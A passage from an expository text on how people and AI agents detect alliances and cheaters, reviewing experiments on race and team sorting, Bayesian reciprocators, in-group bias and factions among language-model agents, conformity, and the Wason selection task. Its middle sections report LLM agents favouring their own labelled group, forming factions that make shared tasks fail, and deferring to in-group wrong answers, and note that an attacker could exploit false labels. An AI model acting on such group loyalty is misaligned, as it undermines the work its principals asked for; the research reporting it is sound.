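Cooperation within each group was enough to weaken sorting by race, even without an enemy or team colours, but it had no detectable effect on sorting by sex. Participants also sorted the volunteers by charity about as strongly as earlier participants had sorted basketball players in identical shirts by team. Pietraszewski and colleagues used the old correction, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the differences between conditions are large.

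They also checked whether any second category had the same effect. When half of the unconnected speakers wore bright red shirts and the other half bright yellow, participants mostly ignored the colours and sorted by race as strongly as before. In an earlier experiment they describe, participants ignored even a large birthmark on the faces of half the speakers, unless they had learned that it marked the speakers' alliances.

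Pietraszewski's 2021 experiment again used rival sports teams, but added a baseline and a better correction. The 396 participants saw the same faces and shirt colours in every condition. In the baseline, the speakers made equally hostile remarks, but nothing suggested that they belonged to teams.

| Condition | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| No teams | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Football teams, no team colours in the memory test | 0.53 | 0.82 |
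| Basketball teams, no team colours in the memory test | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Basketball teams, team colours in the memory test | −0.07 | 0.62 |

In the last condition, Pietraszewski deliberately let participants match sentences to shirts, so the true effect of adding teams probably lies between the result in that row and those in the two rows above it. Sorting by race fell more than sorting by sex in all three comparisons, as the hypothesis predicts.

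### Alliances, or whatever is relevant?

A rival explanation requires no special mechanism for alliances. People may sort others by whatever category stands out in the situation, and a quarrel between teams makes team membership stand out.

One result from the charity experiment fits this explanation rather well. Some participants took a memory test that included only sentences a member of either charity could have said. They had read the same conversation as the others but showed no reliable sign of sorting the volunteers by charity, and they sorted by race more strongly than participants whose test sentences mentioned the groups' work. Pietraszewski and colleagues suggest that the mind stores information about alliances whenever it is available, but retrieves it only when it seems relevant. The same result would also be expected if people sort by any relevant category.

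Sorting by sex hardly changed, which is the best evidence against the rival explanation. If teams merely drew attention away from everything else, sorting by sex should have fallen as much as sorting by race. But it did fall a little in the 2021 basketball conditions, and it may be harder to weaken because sex is useful in more situations. A more decisive experiment would combine race with a category that dominates the conversation but has no bearing on who would help whom, such as whether the speakers work days or nights. If that category weakened sorting by race as much as the charities did, there would be little reason to believe in a mechanism specifically for alliances.

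The evidence that people sort less by race when they learn about other alliances is fairly good, though the experiments with a proper baseline all used students at one Californian university. The evidence for a specialised mechanism is weaker. The memory test measures only how people sort others, not whom they trust, although people tend to favour members of their own group even when an experimenter has assigned the groups arbitrarily. Both explanations share an idea that is useful to a designer of software agents, that the weight of a visible feature should depend on what else the observer knows. If the purchasing agent has records of which sellers delivered, it should keep checking whether the trade association's label predicts delivery.

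### What counts as taking sides

We still need to explain what an observer has to see to conclude that two agents are allies. Pietraszewski (2022), in *Toward a computational theory of social groups*, imagines an engineer who wants to build a machine that understands groups. Telling the engineer that group members "support" one another wouldn't help much, because the engineer would then have to define support for the machine. Pietraszewski tries to define a group, at least during conflict, entirely by who harms whom.

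If one agent attacks another, a third can become involved in only four ways. In each case, two of the three end up in roles that allies would tend to occupy:

| What happens after the first attack | Pietraszewski's term | Likely allies |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker also attacks the third party | Generalisation | Victim and third party |
| The third party attacks the victim | Alliance | Attacker and third party |
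| The victim attacks the third party | Displacement | Attacker and third party |
| The third party attacks the attacker | Defence | Victim and third party |

An attack here is anything that harms its target, so the scheme also applies to agents that never meet physically. Suppose three sellers in the purchasing agent's market, Ash, Birch and Cedar, can file complaints against each other. Cedar has recommended Ash, and the purchasing agent has to work out whether the two are allies, because an ally's recommendation deserves less weight.

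Birch complains about Ash, and Cedar responds by complaining about Birch. Cedar may be defending Ash as an ally, or it may be an impartial seller that opposes whoever starts a dispute. Suppose the purchasing agent initially thinks it equally likely that Cedar is Ash's ally, Birch's ally or impartial, and that, whichever it is, Cedar picks the expected target nine times out of ten. The probability that Cedar is Ash's ally is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9), or about 0.47, and the probability that it is impartial is the same.

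Later, Ash complains about Birch, and Cedar sides with Ash. An impartial seller would probably have opposed Ash this time, so the probability that Cedar is Ash's ally rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01 + 0.09), or about 0.89. If Cedar had opposed Ash, the probability that Cedar was impartial would have been 0.82, and the purchasing agent could have taken the recommendation more seriously.

The order of events affects how much each one changes the estimate. If the purchasing agent had seen only the second dispute, it would already have put the probability of an alliance at 0.82, compared with 0.47 after seeing only the first. Joining an attack is stronger evidence than defending a victim because impartial agents have less reason to do it. Pietraszewski adds that helping an attacker requires a greater sacrifice than defending a victim, other things being equal.

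He accepts that agents can take one of these roles for reasons unconnected with any group, such as finding an attack morally repugnant. Observers therefore need to see, or at least expect, the whole pattern before they treat two agents as a group. People seem to allow for such reasons. *Standing on principle* (2026), a study of how people judge side-taking, found that a side-taker's own moral principle can excuse disloyalty, while other motives can't.

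In Pietraszewski's account, whether two agents are allies also depends on who else is involved, so a permanent list of friends and enemies would not capture it. The two sides in a civil war may fight together against an invader. Similarly, the purchasing agent and an honest seller are opponents when they haggle over the price, but both benefit from getting rid of impostors.

The account covers only conflict, but many alliances, like those within the two charities, involve none. Pietraszewski suggests that exchanges of help might provide the missing building blocks, but doesn't develop the idea. He also presents the account as a theory whose main predictions still need testing.

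### When to stop relying on indirect clues

DeScioli and Kurzban (2009), in *The Alliance Hypothesis for Human Friendship*, suggested that people make friends partly to have supporters in future conflicts. According to an older theory, reciprocal altruism, friends exchange benefits over time. The two theories are hard to tell apart because both predict that people will value generous friends.

Dale and Lewis (2026), in *Friendship and the architecture of alliance detection*, propose comparing how the mind would combine evidence under each theory. Suppose you see a friend who often shares food with you side with your rival. If the food mattered only as a clue to whose side your friend would take, you should now discount it. If friendship is an exchange of benefits, the food should count as much as before, alongside whatever support your friend gives or withholds. They suggest this as a way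 to design experiments but don't report one.

This test may not cleanly separate the two theories, because seeing a friend take sides once doesn't settle where the friend's loyalty lies, as the example of Cedar shows. Even a mind that cared only about alliances should still give some weight to shared food after a single dispute, and ignore it only when the direct evidence is conclusive. An experiment would therefore have to make the friend's loyalty very clear.

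### An agent that looks for its own kind

A different approach is to infer how much an agent cares about others' payoffs, which applies to help as well as to harm. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built a simulated agent that does this, which they call the Bayesian Reciprocator. It cares about another agent's payoff only as far as it believes that the other agent is a reciprocator too. Reciprocator i chooses the action that maximises

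U_i = R_i + Σ B_ij R_j,

where R_i is its own payoff, R_j is the payoff of another agent j, and B_ij is the probability it assigns to j being a reciprocator. The sum runs over all the other agents.

Suppose Bob is a reciprocator and can give up 1 point so that Alice gets 3. Giving is worth −1 + 3B to him, where B is the probability he assigns to Alice being a reciprocator, so he gives if B is greater than 1/3. This threshold is again the ratio of the giver's loss to the recipient's gain, which the share of like-with-like meetings also had to exceed for cooperation to survive.

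Bob starts with B = 0.5. He divides the remaining probability equally between two other types: a selfish agent that values only its own payoff, and an altruist that values everyone's payoff equally. When Alice makes a choice, Bob multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that this type would have made that choice, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If agents do the opposite of what they intend one time in ten, his beliefs after one choice by Alice are as follows:

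| What Alice does | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruist | Bob's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.32 | Give |
| Keeps | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.08 | Keep |
| Keeps, after Bob kept | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | Give |
| Gives, after Bob kept | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.75 | Keep |

In the second row, for example, a reciprocator would have kept only by mistake, so its probability before rescaling is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The figures for a selfish agent and an altruist are 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Dividing 0.05 by the total of 0.3 gives a probability of 0.17 for a reciprocator.

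The third row shows why Bob also has to consider what Alice believes about him. If he has just refused to help her, a reciprocator in her position would conclude that he is probably selfish and refuse too, so her refusal is not evidence that she is selfish. If Bob didn't take her beliefs into account, a single mistake could leave two honest agents permanently refusing to help each other.

This reasoning could go on forever, since Alice's beliefs depend on what she thinks Bob believes about her, and so on. The reciprocator avoids this by estimating that Alice believes what an outsider would conclude from only the events both of them saw.

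As the last row shows, Bob stops helping Alice once he thinks she helps everyone unconditionally. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe their agent as a parochial cooperator. A company might want its purchasing agent to learn from behaviour in this way without taking advantage of anyone who is too generous.

### How it fares against exploiters

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had reciprocators compete with selfish agents and altruists in populations of ten, with successful types spreading. The agents played games with constantly changing payoffs and options, so they couldn't rely on a fixed rule such as copying the partner's last move. Selfish agents did best when each pair played only one or two games. With three or more, reciprocators became the most common type. When each pair played nine games, reciprocators outcompeted selfish agents as long as actions went wrong less than 30% of the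 time.

Reciprocators also did well when no pair ever met twice, provided that enough interactions took place in public. They could then learn about a stranger by watching how it treated others. But selfish agents won when observers misperceived 7.5% of actions or more, even though reciprocators could tolerate more than 20% of actions going wrong if everyone saw the result correctly. Misperceptions are probably more harmful because observers end up with different beliefs about who deserves help while each assumes that the others saw what it saw, so a justified refusal can look selfish.

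In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, reciprocators competed against an agent that always defects and several well-known rules, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. They also faced an extortion strategy, which cooperates just enough to keep its partner cooperating. Reciprocators were the most common type under nearly all the conditions the researchers tried. The older cooperative rules failed when errors exceeded 10%, but reciprocators kept their lead at two to three times that rate. Constant defectors won when games were very short, when errors were very frequent, or when the benefit of cooperation was barely greater than what the cooperator gave up.

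The reciprocator beats simple exploiters because it identifies them within a few moves and then stops helping. The rule "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move that went well and changes one that didn't, keeps cooperating with a constant defector half the time.

A reciprocator can also use a marker, but only to set its starting belief. Suppose a trusted label makes Bob 90% sure that Alice is a reciprocator. If she keeps when a reciprocator would have given, his belief drops to 64%, still high enough for him to help her. If she does it again, it drops to 18% and he stops. Without the label he would have stopped after the first time, so a false label lets her exploit him once more. That's a small loss if Bob deals with Alice for years. In an open market, however, an impostor can take one order from each of a thousand buyers, or return under a new name, and buyers can learn from each other's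 experience only if they share it.

The purchasing agent would also find the inference harder than Bob does. In the simulations, everyone can see what an agent gives up with each choice and who benefits. A buyer often can't tell whether a seller's discount was a real sacrifice or a way to clear unwanted stock, which a selfish seller would also do.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that a reciprocator's behaviour, unlike a green beard, is a signal that nobody can fake without adopting the behaviour itself. This is true in their simulations, where a selfish agent chooses whatever gives it the highest payoff in the current game and no exploiter builds up trust in order to betray it later. But an impostor that delivers twenty small orders and then disappears with the payment for a large one behaves exactly like an honest seller until the last order. The purchasing agent could add this type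 of seller to its list of possibilities, but both types would make the twenty deliveries, so the deliveries wouldn't change the odds between them.

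## Whether to show AI agents each other's group labels

A company that runs several AI agents has to decide what each of them can see about the others. Suppose the company gives its purchasing agent two helpers, one to compare prices and one to check invoices, and the three run on models from different developers. Each message could carry a group label, such as the sender's model or department, or only the sender's individual name. A group label could still cause harm even though all three agents work for the same company, because people take sides over much smaller differences.

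In 1971, Henri Tajfel and colleagues sorted participants into groups by trivial criteria, such as which of two abstract painters they preferred, and asked them to divide rewards between other participants. Participants tended to favour their own group, although its members had no shared history and the giver gained nothing by it. Psychologists call groups like these minimal groups. Spears (2021) explains in *Social Influence and Group Identity* that the research suggests the favouritism comes from sharing a category rather than from being similar.

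### Agents that learned to go by colour

AI agents relied on group markers even before language-model agents became common. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Six players had to pair up and row across a river to reach apples, and paddling properly was worthwhile only if the partner did the same. Each player was purple or teal and wore a unique badge.

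Agents could have used the badges to remember which individuals had rowed well, but colour was easier to see. When colour predicted good rowing during training, every type of agent came to rely on it heavily. Agents whose networks could carry information from one moment to the next relied on it less, as did agents trained where colour predicted good rowing less reliably.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also worked out how much an agent loses this way. Suppose two cooperators get 3 points each, an agent that cooperates with a defector gets 0, and a partner chosen by colour has an even chance of being a cooperator. Their formulas give these average totals:

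| How the agent chooses partners | 2 races | 8 races |
|---|---|---|
| By colour, whatever partners do | 3 | 12 |
| By colour, but it keeps a partner that cooperates and drops one that doesn't | 3.75 | 21 |
| By colour at first, then by how it has seen everyone behave | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| It knows from the start who cooperates | 6 | 24 |

An agent that remembers its own partners gains less than one point over two races, but nine points over eight races. Information about individuals is therefore most useful among agents that meet repeatedly, such as the purchasing agent and its helpers.

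### Favouritism that an activity log misses

Language-model agents respond to group labels without any such training. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, simulated communities of 20 agents for 500 turns. In each turn, one agent met another at random and chose whether to compliment it, cooperate with it, offer it an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise it. The choice changed a score for how much the agents trusted each other, and agents saw their own trust scores when they next chose. Half the agents belonged to a group called Kappa and half to one called Tilon, both meaningless names. Lee ran the simulation on six models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

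Agents treated the two groups alike when Lee hid the labels, but all six models were friendlier to their own group when the labels were visible. For example, compliments made up roughly 91% of the Llama model's actions towards its in-group and 79% towards the out-group, a gap of 12 percentage points. When out-group members didn't get a compliment, they mostly got a neutral response. Across the models and the main types of action, the gaps ranged from 6 to 30 points.

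A company would miss these gaps if it counted its agents' compliments and criticisms without checking who received them. Making the labels visible changed each action's share of the Llama model's total by at most 0.6 percentage points, and no model gossiped or criticised more.

The small differences add up. All trust scores started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 500 turns, agents trusted their own group more, by 0.014 to 0.1 depending on the model, and the gap was still growing. How large it gets depends on the simulation's rules, under which a friendly act raises trust on both sides, so the differences in how agents acted are better evidence about the models themselves.

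Lee also cut the number of times an agent saw a label from as many as 21 per turn to two, and between 34% and 80% of the difference in trust remained. In another change, Lee limited each agent to two offers of cooperation or alliance in every ten of its turns. This did not increase favouritism in any model, although a well-known theory of human conflict predicts that scarcity makes groups more hostile.

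### Factions in a team with a common goal

Lee's agents had no joint task, so the simulation couldn't show whether favouritism makes a team worse at its work. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents a shared goal. The agents ran on open-weight models from three to five families. In one game, they had 20 rounds to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In the other, called Exclusion, they repeatedly voted to remove an agent until only a few remained, and each removal took about two thirds of the votes. In every round, each agent voted and sent a message to two others. The whole group succeeded or failed together, and the rules didn't reward an agent for supporting its own model family.

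Del Giudice and colleagues showed agents each agent's true family, a shuffled and therefore false family, or no family. They counted a group as having factions if agents were more likely to adopt the vote of a peer with their own label than that of another peer, and if the clusters that a statistical method found in the pattern of agreement matched the labels. Factions appeared in all 24 settings with labels and in none of the 12 without.

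Agents formed factions according to the labels they saw, whether or not the labels were true. Factions also formed around arbitrary colours such as teal and coral, so they didn't depend on what agents had learned about particular developers. Agents couldn't reliably correct for a false label. When the researchers gave models a false family label and then asked which family they belonged to, 78% of the answers repeated it.

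The labels also made the groups less successful:

| Task | Agents | No labels | Shuffled labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electing a leader | 9 | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| | 12 | 99% | 96% | 86% |
| | 25 | 99% | 85% | 84% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 95% | 89% |
| | 12 | 83% | 58% | 50% |
| | 25 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Science questions | 9 | 82% | 72% | 75% |
| | 12 | 72% | 62% | 64% |

Del Giudice and colleagues report that the average success rate across the two games fell from 96% without labels to 81% with true ones. This average leaves out Exclusion with 25 agents, where groups nearly always failed anyway. The drops it combines range from 4 percentage points when nine agents elect a leader to more than 30 when twelve play Exclusion.

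Factions can delay a decision. Nine agents need seven votes to elect a leader. If they come from three families of three, any family that insists on its own candidate leaves at most six votes for anyone else. Labelled groups of nine usually agreed eventually, but they took 9.8 rounds on average instead of 6.9 and generated about three quarters more text.

Neither game has a right answer, so agents have to converge on something, and labels give them an obvious way to do it. They may have voted with their own family because it was convenient, rather than because they preferred it. Agents in the election were also told that the leader would be the group's only direct channel to humans, which might have given them a reason to care who won. The results on the science questions partly resolve these doubts. In that task, the group elects an agent whose answer counts for everyone. Labelled groups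 were right less often, even though supporting the agent with the best answer would have benefited every member.

### Whose wrong answer an agent accepts

Labels can also affect what agents accept as true. Solomon Asch devised the standard test for people. He asked participants which of three lines matched another, after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer on his secret instructions. In 1990, Dominic Abrams and colleagues repeated this with psychology students, introducing the other three people as either fellow psychology students or students of ancient history.

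According to InThinking's teaching summary, *Abrams et al (1990)*, participants who answered aloud accepted the wrong answer 58% of the time when it came from the in-group and 8% when it came from the out-group. Among those who wrote their answers privately, the figures were 33% and 26%, and the difference was not significant. Group membership clearly affected what people were willing to say in front of the others. It may also have affected what they believed, but the experiment had only about a dozen people in each condition, too few to tell.

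Across all four conditions, participants accepted 32% of the wrong answers. The experiment had no condition without groups, though later papers sometimes treat 32% as the rate for one. The figure is close to Asch's result, and *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996), a review of 133 studies of this kind, also describes conformity in the 1990 experiment as comparable to Asch's. But the review found that conformity in the United States had declined since Asch's time, so 32% is only a rough baseline.

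Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered questions on line lengths, science and logic after seeing seven peers give the same wrong answer. The peers shared the model's group or belonged to another one. The groups were colours, model families, or AI systems and humans, a division that matters again when alliances between AI agents threaten outsiders. The table gives the share of trials in which a model abandoned its own answer for the peers' wrong one:

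| Who gave the wrong answer | Model answers directly | Model writes out its reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Peers without a group label | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| In-group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Out-group | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The effects run in the same direction as in people but are much smaller. Meaningless colours produced the largest difference: models accepted 16.4% of wrong answers from peers with their own colour and 4.2% from peers with the other. Having models write out their reasoning roughly halved their conformity to unlabelled peers. It also reduced the average effect of groups to a level that could be due to chance, although colours still had a small effect.

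Overall, these labels didn't make models more likely to accept wrong answers. If in-group and out-group majorities are equally common, models that answer directly accept about 12% of the wrong answers, slightly fewer than without labels. But whoever controls the labels can raise that figure to 17%, which gives an attacker a reason to claim a false identity. The test also overstates the benefit of distrusting the out-group, because the majority was always wrong. A model that discounts other groups' answers would presumably also do so when they are right.

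Soffer and colleagues then added one peer that gave the correct answer. In Asch's experiments, a single such ally reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. But when models faced a wrong in-group majority, a correct peer from the out-group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. If the company labelled its agents by developer, the invoice checker might therefore make the others more confident in a mistake by pointing it out. When models wrote out their reasoning, the correct peer no longer raised conformity.

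### When favouring the group has a price

In Tajfel's experiments, participants lost nothing by favouring their own group, and neither did language models in earlier tests that had them divide points between members of two groups. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) examines whether a group label still matters when giving leaves the giver with less.

Eight agents belong to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, every agent divides points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Each agent then makes a series of separate decisions about how to divide ten points. Chen varies whether the agent can see the earlier rounds and the labels. In one version of the task, the agent has to give away all ten points, and in the other it can keep any number of them.

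When agents had to give away all their points, the label alone produced strong favouritism. Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models Chen tested responded clearly to the label, which added a median of about 6 points among those twelve to the gap between what the in-group and the out-group received. When agents could keep points, the label added only about 2.

Part of this drop occurs because agents that could keep points had fewer to give away. In one test, they kept about four, which left about six to divide, and the label then added about 2.6 points to the gap. Relative to the points given away, favouritism still fell, but by less than the raw figures suggest. Keeping points is also a rather artificial incentive for a language model, which can't spend them.

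With this cost in place, what agents had seen mattered more than the label. In 11 of the 15 models, seeing the ten earlier rounds widened the gap by about 3.5 to 8 points. Most models also favoured strangers who had the right label but had not taken part in those rounds. Some smaller models were sensitive to wording, and for GPT-4.1 mini the effect of history disappeared when Chen rewrote the instructions in plain prose.

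Chen then replaced the real rounds with invented ones. The figures below show how many more points out of ten an agent gave to the in-group candidate than to the out-group candidate. A negative figure means that it favoured the out-group:

| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had divided evenly | Own group had favoured the other | Groups favoured themselves, but this in-group candidate was stingy and this outsider generous |
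|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

The agents mostly copied what they had seen their own group do, even when that meant favouring the other group. With a fixed loyalty, they would have favoured their own group whatever it had done. The last column shows that most models, though not the four smallest from OpenAI, gave more weight to an individual's past behaviour than to its group. People may treat skin colour in much the same way, if the alliance-detection hypothesis is right.

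The label still matters because it can start this process. Chen assigned agents to groups at random, so only the labels could have divided them when the real rounds began. A preference of a point or two would then have become part of the history that every agent saw and copied.

### What this leaves of the other results

Chen's result weakens Lee's conclusions the most. An agent loses nothing by complimenting another, or by cooperating under Lee's rules, so the bias might be much smaller if helping meant losing something. Lee's design also can't separate the effect of the label from that of history, since agents see trust scores that earlier favouritism has already shaped. The warning about activity logs holds despite both points, because a log that leaves out who received each action can't reveal favouritism, whatever its cause.

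The conformity test is less exposed because it measures what a model accepts as true, not how generous it is. Models in that test also have no history with their peers, so the differences must come from the labels. But accepting a wrong answer had no consequences for the models, and Soffer and colleagues didn't test whether the effect would persist if it did. The effect nearly disappears when models write out their reasoning, which suggests that it is fairly fragile.

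The finding of Del Giudice and colleagues holds up best. An individual agent loses nothing by voting with its own family, but doing so can make the whole group fail, and the researchers measured that failure directly. Agents may have formed factions because of the labels alone, or because they saw others voting as a bloc and copied them, as Chen's account would suggest. Either way, a company that wants the job done suffers the same loss, and removing the labels prevented it.

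It is less clear how far this applies to the strongest models. Del Giudice and colleagues used only modest-sized open-weight models, and three of the newest models in Chen's experiments barely responded to labels. GPT-6 Astra divided the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies during the real rounds and the decisions that followed them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also divided the points evenly.

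The invented histories show that this even-handedness can be misleading. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured their own group by more than five points after seeing others do so. GPT-6 Astra reacted strongly when the invented history showed only others' decisions, but hardly at all when it showed only its own. It had stayed fair in the real rounds because it started with an even division and then saw only even divisions. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It copied generosity towards the other group but almost no favouritism towards its own.

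A team made up entirely of such models might therefore stay fair even with visible labels. But if a few agents that favour their own group joined the team, the rest could copy them. A company that tests each model separately would miss this, so it should test the mixture of models it plans to use.

### What to show agents about each other

The simplest way to prevent factions is to hide the labels. Del Giudice and colleagues suggest leaving each model's name out of what agents see, while the software that coordinates them keeps it for assigning work and tracing faults. In their games, this removed the factions and raised the success rate. Models could in principle recognise their own family by its writing style, but the similarity in style they measured was far too slight to explain the factions.

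The company should hide the labels from the start. Chen's agents still favoured their own group when a decision omitted the labels, because they could match the names to groups shown in the log of earlier rounds. Giving the candidates new names reduced the favouritism to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, but it also meant that agents could no longer match a candidate to its record. A company that regularly renamed its agents would therefore lose useful information about individuals along with the bias.

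Agents that divide up work also need to know what the others can do. The purchasing agent has to send invoices to an agent that can check them, whatever model that agent runs on. Del Giudice and colleagues therefore propose showing only the capabilities that matter to the task, though they didn't test this. A capability label, like a label for a data format, can be fairly reliable because an agent gains little by attracting work that it will visibly fail at.

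However, a capability can become a group label. If five agents are titled "reviewer" and five "buyer", the agents in each group share a visible category, as those with teal and coral labels did. Describing each agent's skills separately would probably reduce this risk.

Labels that claim broad quality are more dangerous than labels that name specific skills. In a study by Soffer and colleagues, models accepted 19.6% of wrong answers from peers labelled "safety-aligned", compared with 13.3% from unlabelled peers and 6.2% from peers described as lacking this credential. The company should therefore show other agents only the capabilities it has tested, not those an agent claims for itself.

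A third possibility is to show each agent's past behaviour. For the stronger models in Chen's experiments, an individual's record mattered more than its group. After a group member cheated, 14 of the 15 OpenAI models gave nothing to that member and treated the rest of the group almost as before. Records are most useful when agents meet repeatedly, as in the boat races, and they raise the same questions about reputation as any system for detecting cheats.

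Showing a group label beside an agent's record can undo some of the record's benefit. GPT-4.1 gave the generous outsider 1.6 points more than the stingy member of its own group when labels were hidden, but 0.5 points less when they were visible. GPT-4o changed in the same way. The smallest models favoured their own group even when labels were hidden, so records are a weaker safeguard for a company that uses cheap models.

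Records also put newcomers at a disadvantage. When an agent joined a new group in Chen's experiments, most models gave about 9 points to an established member and about 1 to the newcomer. The company could reduce this disadvantage by giving each new agent a few small jobs to start its record.

For its own team, the company would probably do best to hide group labels and show tested skills and individual records. Soffer and colleagues add that each agent should give its own answer before it sees anyone else's, so that a wrong majority is less likely to sway it. If the price checker and the invoice checker disagree, the company can then compare their evidence.

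Outside sellers are a different case because their labels may contain information that the purchasing agent needs. The trade association's label, for example, was worth 26 points to the agent until impostors copied it. The company could have an ordinary program combine such a label with records of past deliveries and give the purchasing agent only the resulting probability that the seller is honest. This would use the label as evidence without letting the agent take sides based on it, though none of these studies tested such an arrangement.

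## Checking whether a partner has cheated

Past records help an agent choose partners only if someone has correctly judged whether each partner did what it agreed to do. A cheater takes the benefit of a cooperative arrangement without meeting its requirement. To detect one, an agent has to check the rule "if you take the benefit, you must meet the requirement", and people are bad at checking most if-then rules.

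A puzzle called the selection task, devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in the 1960s, shows this. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show D, F, 3 and 7. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether any of them breaks this rule?

*If a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other.*

The answer is D and 7. The D card breaks the rule if there is no 3 behind it, and the 7 card breaks it if there is a D behind it. The F card can't break the rule, and neither can the 3 card, because other letters may also go with a 3. Most people choose only the D, or the D and the 3. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) report in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence* that usually only 5–30% of people answer correctly when the rule merely describes something. People do no better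 when the subject is familiar, such as what they drink with their breakfast cereal.

Now suppose you lend your car to friends on one condition:

*If you borrow my car, you must fill up the tank.*

Each card now stands for a friend. One side shows whether the friend borrowed the car, and the other shows whether they filled the tank. You can see "borrowed the car", "did not borrow the car", "filled the tank" and "did not fill the tank". You need to check the friend who borrowed the car and the friend who didn't fill the tank. This puzzle has the same logical form as the first, but 65–80% of people solve problems like it.

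### When the logical answer misses the cheater

The psychologist Leda Cosmides thought that natural selection had given people a procedure for finding cheaters, since cooperators do badly if they can't avoid them. The usual explanation at the time for why people were better at checking some rules than others was familiarity. For example, people might be good at checking a rule about the legal drinking age because they remember somebody breaking it.

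*The logic of social exchange* (Cosmides, 1989) used unfamiliar rules, so that students could not rely on memories of people breaking them. One rule was that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. Some students read a story that made this rule a social contract, in which cassava root was a scarce benefit that men had to earn by getting the tattoo. Others read a story in which the rule only described what men ate, because men with and without tattoos lived in different places and perhaps just ate whatever grew nearby.

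If students did better on the contract, it might only be because contracts help people to think logically. Cosmides tested this by switching the two halves of the rule. In the car example, the switched rule would be "If you fill up the tank, you borrow my car." Logically, this rule is broken only by someone who fills the tank and doesn't borrow the car, but that person is no cheater:

| Card | Logic: original rule | Logic: switched rule | Looking for cheaters |
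|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed the car | Check | Ignore | Check |
| Did not borrow the car | Ignore | Check | Ignore |
| Filled the tank | Ignore | Check | Ignore |
| Did not fill the tank | Check | Ignore | Check |

Cosmides ran four experiments, each with 24 Harvard students. Two presented the contract as a law of the tribe and two as a private deal between two people:

| Problem and answer | Law | Private deal |
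|---|---|---|
| Original contract, answer that is both logical and finds cheaters | 75% | 71% |
| Unfamiliar description, logical answer | 21% | 25% |
| Letters and numbers, logical answer | 25% | 29% |
| Familiar rule about travel, logical answer | 46% | 38% |
| Switched contract, answer that finds cheaters | 67% | 75% |
| Switched contract, logical answer | 4% | 0% |

Familiarity can't explain the results in the first row, and better logic can't explain those in the last two. *Darwinian algorithms and the Wason selection task* (1993) describes further experiments with 760 people that replicated the advantage for contracts, including when each person solved only one problem.

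The switched-contract experiment shows that people respond to the bargain instead of the literal sentence, but it doesn't show that they have a special mechanism for doing so. Anyone who hears that filling the tank gets you the car will understand that you can't have the car without filling the tank. People could infer this rule from what they know about bargains and then check it with ordinary reasoning.

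### Cheating, or any broken rule?

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn a general scheme for permissions. If an action has a precondition, they check those who took the action and those who didn't meet the precondition. Social contract problems would then be easy because social contracts are one kind of permission. In one of their experiments, 61% of participants solved a problem with an abstract permission rule, about taking "action A" after satisfying "precondition P". Only 19% solved a problem with a rule about letters and numbers. Cosmides objected that only the permission problem restated its rule in different words, and that everyone has experience of meeting preconditions.

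A better test compares permissions that differ only in whether they allow somebody to gain something. Cosmides and colleagues told Stanford students about a tribe whose members had to tie a piece of red volcanic rock around one ankle before doing a certain thing. Each version had 25 participants:

| What requires the red rock | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Going out at night | 80% |
| Staying at home at night | 52% |
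| Taking out the garbage | 44% |
| Taking out the garbage, where this is dangerous and the rock gives protection | 72% |

The students did best when breaking the rule would bring a benefit they wanted. If people used one scheme for all permissions, these rules should have been about equally easy. The last row doesn't fit cheater detection either, because nobody cheats by risking their own safety. Cosmides and colleagues explain it with a second evolved mechanism, for noticing when someone hasn't taken a precaution. Even the two rules with neither benefit nor danger were easier than most descriptions, so perhaps a general understanding of permission also helps a little.

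### Theft and honest mistakes

A buyer loses the same amount whether a seller stole the money or forgot the order, but a thief is more likely to cause another loss. *Coevolution of cooperation, causal cognition and mindreading* (2010) argues that cooperators can find each other only by detecting intentions, which partners can hide or fake. A mechanism that evolved to help cooperators find each other should look for deliberate violations and largely ignore accidents.

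To test this, Cosmides and colleagues wrote a story about Dover High, an excellent school. Only students who live in Dover City may attend, because its residents pay higher taxes to support it. The participant supervises four volunteers who assign students to schools, and has to decide which students' documents to check. The correct choices are the student assigned to Dover High and the student who lives in another town. The rule stayed the same, but the volunteers differed:

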